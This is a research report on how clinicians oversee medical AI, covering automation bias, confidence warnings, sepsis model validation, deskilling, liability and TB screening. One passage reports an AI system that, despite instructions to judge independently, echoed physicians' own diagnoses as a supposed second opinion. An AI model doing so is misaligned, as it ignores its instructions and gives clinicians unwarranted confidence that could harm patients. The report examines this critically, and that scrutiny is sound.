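Compared with ordinary sources, the gain was 9.9 percentage points with the AI first (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points with the AI second (4.0 to 9.6). The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. Neither group did better than the AI alone. (The paper's summary gives the AI 90%, which is close to its median score.)

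The order made a clearer difference to the final diagnosis and next steps, where physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This is some evidence against the common assumption that a clinician should always answer first. But order wasn't the only difference between the groups, because physicians in the second-opinion group saw the comparison table automatically, while the others had to ask for it.

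The second-opinion group also scored 75% on its first answers, so part of its improvement may have come from looking at the case again. After the AI's advice, its scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues noticed that the AI could anchor on the physician's answers. They had told it to analyse each case before considering those answers, but it didn't reliably do so. In a sample of second-opinion cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not seen any answers, its list for the same kind of case contained all three only 3% of the time.

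A physician may become more confident without good reason if the software repeats their own idea as a second opinion. A developer could avoid this by having the software produce its answer before it receives the physician's, and hide its answer until the physician has finished. The trial did not test that arrangement.

Everett and colleagues used the same cases as Goh, Gallo and colleagues, who had found little benefit from ordinary access to GPT-4. Everett's team credits the improvement to how their system structured the collaboration. That is plausible, but only 8% of their physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so experience may explain part of it.

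### Warnings beside the advice

After finding that physicians with AI training still followed flawed advice, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes their trial of 72 physicians, who had also had AI training. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

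One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a numerical rating and traffic light for the case in question. The registered protocol on ClinicalTrials.Veeva explains how the light works. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the colour:

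- red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests
- orange if it is higher than that but below 100%
- green only if it is 100%

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points in each. The true effect could be quite small, since the interval starts close to zero.

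Everyone in the warning group saw both the accuracy figure and the traffic light, so the trial can't separate their effects. The light was probably more useful, because the accuracy figure is the same for every case. The figure can change how much a physician trusts the AI overall, but it can't show which recommendations to doubt.

NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that a generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions in a trial but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes.

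### When the rating models share the error

The traffic light works only if at least one of the rating models gives the mistaken suggestion a low rating. For example, the GP's patient had a clot in the lung, but the software suggested pneumonia. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the three models rate the suggestion at 95%, 60% and 55%, the average is 70% and the light is red.

But all three models would use the same record, with its mistyped fever and no mention of the ankle cast. They might rate the suggestion at 98%, 96% and 97%, which would give an orange light. If they all rated it 100%, the GP would see a green light, the strongest possible endorsement, for a wrong diagnosis.

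Using more models to catch ChatGPT's mistakes helps much less if they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose three models each miss 20% of them. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss 0.8% of the mistakes (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or 8 in every 1,000. If they always miss the same ones, all three will miss 200 in every 1,000, so the extra two models add nothing.

Different models probably share some of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLMs' errors are correlated, more strongly among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. In the warning trial, GPT-5.1 rated recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which comes from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that looking for contradictions won't reveal a shared error if the models make it consistently.

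The trial may overstate how well the traffic light would work in practice. The researchers planted the errors, so the rating models had not made them and could probably recognise them fairly easily. Similar models are more likely to make the same errors that ChatGPT makes on its own.

An AI system's answers can all agree and still be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a medical question-answering system produce eight answers to each exam question. On one set of questions, all eight answers agreed immediately in 746 cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 100 of them (13.4%). The models were small, so the rate is probably lower for the strongest current models, but the agreement did not show which answers were wrong.

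The researchers then searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the system to reconsider. Depending on the test, it changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. Challenging the system this way therefore gives some extra information about which answers are wrong, but it left most of the wrong answers unchanged.

A green light means only that three models agree, and the label beside it should make that clear. A physician who reads it as confirmation might stop looking for other evidence.

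### Making clinicians think before they see the advice

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a deliberate pause to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, built three into software that gives AI advice:

- **Update:** the user answers first, then sees the advice and can change the answer.
- **Wait:** the user sees the case immediately but has to wait 30 seconds for the advice.
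- **On demand:** the user sees the advice only after clicking a button.

The 199 participants were online workers, not clinicians. They looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement for it. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table gives the results for that first choice:

| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown immediately | Forced reflection |
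|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. It did not noticeably improve their overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, their accuracy was about five percentage points lower when the advice was right, so they seem to have become more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

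People found the forced-reflection designs more complex. They also tended to do better on questions with wrong advice when they liked and trusted the system less. A hospital that buys the software its doctors prefer may therefore get the software they check least. But doctors don't always dislike having to answer first. In Everett's trial, 95% of the physicians who answered first said they would use the tool in their daily work.

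Another drawback is the added time. A 30-second wait before each of the 120 draft reports in the earlier example would take up the clinician's entire hour. In Everett's trial, cases took an average of 688 seconds when the physician answered first and 631 when the AI did, although that difference could be due to chance.

Letting people ask for AI advice saves time when they don't need it, but they tend to ask when they are unsure. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people comparing faces followed advice more often when they had requested it, whether it was right or wrong. Those who did not ask avoided some bad advice but missed some good advice, and their overall performance did not change significantly.

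A medical experiment gives stronger reason for doubt. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. Half the participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, and the other half saw the advice first.

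Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, people who answered before seeing the advice were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The initial answers of the group that answered first had not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, so people in that group were giving up right answers to follow a system that was by then always wrong.

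Only six of the 48 participants reported noticing the decline without being prompted. Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the claim of 96% accuracy may have led people to doubt themselves instead of the software. If so, an accuracy figure meant as a warning can have the opposite effect when the software stops working properly.

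The experiment was artificial, since real software rarely fails so quickly and completely. The researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture in the last block, which may have confused participants. Still, the experiment suggests that making clinicians answer first does not by itself make them willing to defend that answer.

Recording that answer can still be worthwhile because it lets a hospital see which diagnoses clinicians change after seeing the advice, and whether the changes are improvements. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that independent assessment may help prevent deskilling, the loss of a clinician's own ability through regular use of AI, though their experiment was too short to show this.

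### Showing advice only when the AI is confident

Another approach is to hide the advice that is most likely to mislead. Radiologists in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did worse when they saw uncertain AI predictions. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of those researchers, in which AI would read the cases where it is confident and clinicians would read the rest, seeing AI advice only when they are unsure.

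Software that withholds an answer is said to abstain. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) explains that it can then ask for more information about the patient or pass the case to a clinician. For the GP's patient, a question about recent injuries would have been more useful than a guess or a blank panel, because the answer would have revealed the ankle cast.

LLMs may not reliably abstain when they should. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* cites research in which medical LLMs often gave an answer even when they had the option to abstain. A hospital therefore can't assume that an LLM will indicate when it lacks important information.

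Hospitals also cannot assume that clinicians behave normally when the software abstains. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 US clinicians. As in the heatmap experiment, the patients had acute respiratory failure with three possible causes. A patient could have any combination of these causes, and the clinicians decided which to treat.

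All the clinicians began with three cases without AI. In the next six, one group saw every prediction, including wrong ones. For the other group, the software hid the wrong predictions and showed a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood the message did not mean the patient was free of the disease.

When the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Hiding the predictions restored some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians became more likely to leave a disease untreated than when they had no AI. The effect was strongest among those who had not used AI in their practice.

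Perhaps some participants took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, despite the instructions. Undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in acute respiratory failure. The experiment was also unusually favorable to selective display, because the researchers knew the right diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction, whereas software in a hospital has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

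### Choosing a confidence threshold

A hospital that wants to hide weak advice must decide how confident the software has to be before its advice appears. Suppose the hospital collects 1,000 cases that a clinician and the software diagnosed independently, and later learns which diagnoses were correct. It sorts the cases by the software's confidence and counts W, the cases where only the software was right, and R, the cases where only the clinician was right.

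Suppose also that clinicians have a RAIR and an RSR of 60%. They accept 60% of the good advice that could correct them and give up 40% of their right answers when the advice is wrong. Showing the advice would then have these effects:

| AI confidence | Cases | W | R | Answers corrected (60% of W) | Answers spoiled (40% of R) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 60 | 10 | 36 | 4 | +32 |
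| 80% to 94% | 250 | 30 | 20 | 18 | 8 | +10 |
| Below 80% | 150 | 15 | 45 | 9 | 18 | −9 |

The hospital gains the most right answers, 42, with a threshold of 80%. It gains 33 if it shows all the advice (32 + 10 − 9) and 32 with a threshold of 95%.

That calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If spoiling an answer does three times as much harm as correcting one prevents, the middle group becomes a net loss (18 − 3 × 8 = −6), and the hospital should use a threshold of 95%.

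It also assumes that clinicians who see no advice do as well as they would without the software. If the message that the AI has abstained caused ten extra mistakes in the 150 hidden cases, the gain at the 80% threshold would fall from 42 to 32. The hospital would then do about as well by showing all the advice, at least if it counts all errors equally.

A hospital can get W and R from a trial in shadow mode, since clinicians don't see the advice. RAIR and RSR depend on how clinicians respond to the advice, so the hospital also needs to test that. The confidence figures need to be reliable too. The X-ray model that was 99.3% confident in a wrong diagnosis would have passed any of these thresholds. The hospital should therefore check the threshold again on new cases, especially after a change in the software or the patients.

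### Letting AI decide how many radiologists read a mammogram

AI can also direct human attention to the cases that need it most. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned women to this standard procedure or to one that worked as follows:

1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
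2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 to 10.
4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

About 90% of the examinations in the AI group were each read by one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. No woman received an all-clear from the software alone. The AI determined how much human attention each examination got, but people still decided whom to recall.

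The final results cover 105,915 women and appear in two papers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reports the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

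| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44.2%. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without it, counting interval cancers as missed. The AI group had more recalls but nearly the same number of false alarms (772 compared with 765).

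The interval cancer result matters most for safety. A radiologist who reads an examination alone, knowing that the AI gave it a low score, might search it less carefully. If that led to many missed tumours, the interval cancer rate should have been higher with AI. It was 12% lower, at 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

That reduction could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to count the AI procedure as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The procedure met that standard, but the trial doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers.

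The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Of the additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found more than two years later, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can show how much the earlier diagnoses help.

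The trial also cannot show which part of the procedure produced the benefit, because the software assigned the readers, displayed a score and marked suspicious areas. The marks may have helped radiologists find more cancers, while the allocation may have accounted for most of the reduction in work. The trial used one product at four sites in southwest Sweden. Countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram have no second reading to eliminate.

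The risk score below which a mammogram skips its second reader can be set much higher than the score below which no radiologist reads it. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes an earlier study in which software excluded the lowest-risk mammograms before any radiologist saw them. One version would have reduced the workload by 17% but excluded 1% of the examinations that showed cancer. In MASAI, a radiologist could still find a cancer that the software had scored as low-risk, and the workload fell by more than twice as much.

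## What hospitals monitor, and who answers for errors

Some faults in an AI tool show up only across many patients, so hospitals share the oversight with individual clinicians. Hospitals can test a tool on local patients before relying on it, track its accuracy over time and by patient group, collect incident reports, and switch it off if it performs badly.

### The sepsis alert that missed two-thirds of cases

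The Epic Sepsis Model spread to hundreds of US hospitals before outside researchers had evaluated it properly. It gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, compared those scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. With an alert at a score of 6 or higher, the published figures give this result:

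| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and about one alert in eight was correct. Even the correct alerts added little, because doctors gave antibiotics in time to all but 183 of the 843 patients correctly flagged.

Epic, the developer, had reported much better accuracy. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think the company's analysis was wrong. According to Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), Singh said Epic had used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A score that rises after a doctor has ordered antibiotics may look accurate in a dataset, but the doctor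 learns nothing new from it.

Results at some other hospitals differed from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under the curve ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations. The same product was no better than guessing in one place and fairly good in another, so a hospital could not have known how well it would perform there without testing it.

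### What has changed since 2021

Epic released a second version in 2022 and lets hospitals adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version did better than the old one at every site. The researchers also worked out what score each site would need as its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

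| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second row is a good argument for local testing. Michigan's software had the same name as Emory's and came from the same company, but if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer.

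The accuracy figures also leave out some sepsis patients. The new version can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded people who already had sepsis by then and had no count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches about 42% of all cases.

False alarms are still common. To catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the hospital. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate. The study did not test whether the new version saves lives.

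According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Tracking a tool after launch

Hospitals can most easily test a tool in shadow mode before staff depend on it. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently, but the four health systems already relied on sepsis alerts and couldn't turn them off for a study.

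After launch, the alerts can distort the records that a hospital uses to judge them. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if, among other things, a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which can cause a doubtful case to be recorded as sepsis and make the alert look correct. To check for this, Wong and colleagues compared sepsis rates before and after the change and found no significant difference.

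Checking accuracy by patient group takes more data than one hospital may have. Michigan's four months of records included 1,345 visits with sepsis, but only 45 involved Hispanic patients. If the model had caught 27 of those 45, or 60%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 73%, which is too wide to rule out a serious disadvantage. Hospitals can get a clearer answer by collecting data for longer or combining results with others. In the four health systems, accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group. Beyond that, the researchers saw no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

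Incident reports can reveal faults that don't show up in averages, such as the mistyped temperature in the earlier example. A useful report includes the software version, what the screen showed and what the clinician did next. But staff are more likely to report a false alert than a missing one, so a hospital also has to review missed diagnoses and check what the tool showed in each case.

A hospital can more easily decide to switch a tool off if it has agreed in advance what result would trigger that decision, who can give the order and how staff will work without the tool. Singh called for models that hospitals can test easily and turn off if they aren't useful. The EU AI Act will require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems, report serious incidents and suspend any system they have reason to think presents a risk, but these duties won't apply to most medical devices for more than a year.

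US hospitals say they do a good deal of this already. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI built into their record system. Those that did gave these answers for 2024:

| | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy | 82% | 71% |
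| Checked for bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 79% | 58% |

These figures probably overstate how much checking hospitals do. About half the hospitals responded, usually through one senior IT manager, and a "yes" could mean a monthly audit or a single test. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to check models locally. Chang and colleagues also found that 74% of hospitals made more than one body accountable for evaluation. Sharing accountability can bring in more expertise, but it may leave nobody with clear authority to switch a model off.

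### How to read an override rate

A hospital can easily count how often clinicians reject the software's advice, but this override rate is an ambiguous measure of oversight. A very low rate could mean that the tool is rarely wrong or that clinicians are not checking it.

Suppose two hospitals each run a tool on 1,000 scans, and radiologists at both override it 20 times:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
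|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI results | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong results overridden | 18 | 15 |
| Right results overridden | 2 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong diagnoses at the end | 4 | 90 |

Hospital B has a worse tool, and its radiologists catch only 15% of the tool's errors, compared with 90% at Hospital A. But neither hospital can tell this from its override rate, because neither knows which AI results were wrong.

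Testing radiologists on cases with known answers can distinguish the two hospitals. Each hospital could mix 40 old scans, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy or later events, into its radiologists' ordinary work. The AI result is wrong on 20 of these scans and right on the other 20. If the radiologists perform as before, they will override 18 of the 20 wrong results at Hospital A and 3 at Hospital B. The scans with correct AI results are included to identify radiologists who catch errors only because they reject nearly every result.

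With 20 errors per hospital, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 70% to 97% for Hospital A and 5% to 36% for Hospital B. Twenty errors are enough to show that Hospital B has a problem but too few to rank individual radiologists. The hospital should spread the test scans over several weeks and keep the reports out of patients' records. Radiologists would become suspicious if they saw a run of errors in one morning. Errors the tool has made are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot.

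A high override rate is just as ambiguous. At Michigan's threshold, 13% of the patients whom the second sepsis model flagged had sepsis, so doctors would have been right to dismiss the alert for the other 87%. Managers who treat every override as disobedience will push clinicians to accept more bad advice.

### Colonoscopists before and after AI

A hospital can safely switch off an AI tool only if its staff can still do the work without it. Concern about deskilling, the loss of skills through reliance on AI, grew after a study of colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen.

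Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

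| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The software seems to help when compared with AI-off days in the same period, but doctors using it found adenomas no more often than they had before it arrived (last row). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had made doctors in the comparison group worse at unaided detection.

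However, this was an observational before-and-after comparison, and the centres' workload also rose between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

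It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused without it. The number of advanced adenomas found, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy.

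In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) described the change as "skill reallocation", in which doctors who no longer have to watch every frame for growths can give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommended measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommended AI-off sessions for trainees. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

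A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
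| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out a meaningful loss. Conditions also differed, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any effect may therefore fade once the software is gone, which would help a hospital that retires a tool but do little for one whose software fails for an afternoon.

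The colonoscopy studies provide only indirect evidence on the WHO's 2024 warning that clinicians who lose their skills may be unable to overrule an AI system, because the researchers measured how doctors performed without AI, not whether they corrected it. A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas may still be able to dismiss a mark on a harmless fold. But finding an adenoma that the software did not mark requires the skill that seems to have weakened among doctors in Poland. If the WHO is right, omission errors are therefore likely to increase first.

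### The WHO on blame

If a clinician misses a growth that the software also missed, several people may share responsibility. The WHO's 2021 expert group accepted that clinicians could answer for their own mistakes in using a tool they had been trained to use. But in the ITU edition of the guidance, the group gives three reasons not to hold them solely accountable:

- They do not control the technology or its recommendations.
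- They may be unable to understand how the system reached its answer.
- The hospital may have chosen the tool for them.

The group added that blaming clinicians would make them "scapegoats" and let developers avoid accountability. It proposed that companies that profit from AI also bear responsibility for its harms. When a whole health system adopts a tool, the group thought accountability might rest with the institution that "selected, validated and deployed it". This fits the sepsis case, because a hospital could have found from its own records that the model missed two-thirds of cases, while a doctor at the bedside could not have known.

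The group did not want to excuse clinicians entirely, because someone who can never be at fault has less reason to check. Some experimental evidence supports this. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. But the participants were students who had the means to check the aid. Accountability would help much less for the clinician who has 120 draft reports and 30 seconds for each.

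In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human protects the technological system, even though that person may have had little control over what happened.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but years of automation had also given them little practice at flying by hand in those conditions. Public attention fell mainly on the pilots. A hospital could create the same situation by letting clinicians' skills decline and then relying on them to rescue the patient when the software fails.

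### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with AI

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that overruling AI can be legally risky. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended a treatment and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended something unusual, participants did not similarly favour a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

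In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. They tended to judge the radiologist less harshly when told how often the AI was wrong.

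When few flagged patients have the disease, a radiologist who dismisses a flag will usually be right. Jurors see only the case that went wrong, so the dismissal can look careless to them. A hospital's records of the AI's accuracy on its own patients could therefore help defend a clinician who made a reasonable decision.

Participants in these studies read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. But if doctors believe juries think this way, they have a reason to follow the AI even when they doubt it. Fear of blame would then encourage automation bias instead of preventing it, which would undermine the WHO's argument.

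### Liability law in the EU and the United States

EU law is about to make it easier to sue developers. A new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Products on the market by that date stay under the 1985 rules, which did not clearly cover software.

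The directive can also make a hospital liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a tool outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Adjusting a model to local patients with the developer's procedure probably doesn't count as such a modification, but a hospital that retrains a model by itself runs a greater risk of liability.

Each country's law still governs negligence claims against doctors and hospitals. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025 after the member states failed to agree.

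In the United States, claims against clinicians depend mainly on state malpractice law. Courts usually ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have, and following or rejecting AI advice does not settle that question. The standard could shift as AI becomes more common, and failing to use a reliable tool may one day count as negligence. Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence and sometimes for their own, such as in choosing or maintaining equipment.

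Patients face more obstacles in suing an American developer. Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and a manufacturer can sometimes meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, found so few court decisions on medical AI that they had to draw on cases about older software. They advise hospitals to negotiate who pays for errors when they buy a tool. If the contract shifts the developer's liability to the hospital, the hospital can end up bearing the costs of errors in a model it can't inspect or repair, although it can still test the model and switch it off.

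## Where AI makes the decision without a clinician

Some health services use autonomous AI, whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the individual case. People still decide where to use it and what happens after each result. The WHO has recommended autonomous AI for one task, reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis.

### Tuberculosis screening

In its 2021 guideline on tuberculosis (TB) screening, the WHO states that "computer-aided detection software programmes may be used in place of human readers". The recommendation covers digital chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over, both for screening, which looks for TB in people who have not sought care, and for triage, which sorts patients who have come to a clinic. The WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in a later guideline on TB and other illnesses.

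The process usually works like this:

1. A radiographer takes the X-ray.
2. The software gives it a score for signs of TB.
3. The programme compares the score with a threshold it has chosen in advance.
4. People above the threshold get a laboratory test, usually of their sputum. People below it normally get no further test for TB.

The software therefore never diagnoses TB or starts treatment by itself. What it does decide alone is that somebody doesn't need the laboratory test.

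The WHO's guideline group considered three independent evaluations of three products, without knowing the brand names. The evaluators had set each product's threshold to catch about 90% of TB cases. The results varied widely between places:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software, screening | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| Human readers, screening | 82–93% | 14–63% |
| Software, triage | 90–91% | 25–79% |
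| Human readers, triage | 89–96% | 36–63% |

The group concluded that the software and human readers differed little. It rated the certainty of the evidence as low and made the recommendation conditional, so countries need not follow it. In screening, neither the software nor the human readers reached the WHO's target of 70% specificity.

The laboratory test makes the low specificity tolerable. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, 20 of whom have TB, using software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 50%. It flags 18 people with TB and 490 without it. Testing all 508 in the laboratory can clear nearly all of the 490. But the software also misses two people with TB, and nobody checks their results.

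In many places, the realistic alternative to the software is a general practitioner without radiology training, or no reader at all. The guideline group thought its comparison might underestimate the software because the human readers in the evaluations were probably more skilled than those in ordinary clinics. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* reports that such software detects 86% to 91% of TB cases, at least as well as general physicians, and can run without internet access.

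The products the group assessed detect only TB, so they can miss another lung disease on the same X-ray. The same product at the same threshold can also perform quite differently in two populations, so the WHO considers it essential to adjust the threshold locally. Scott (2025) notes that the right threshold for community screening, where TB is less common than in clinics, is still unclear.

The WHO has since developed standards for products that do this job. A draft specification from the WHO (2024) covers software intended to replace a human reader and excludes software that only assists one. The software replaces the radiologist's decision, but trained radiographers still take the X-rays and check their quality. In June 2025 the WHO announced that six products had met its performance standards, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of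 TB* (2025). The WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15.

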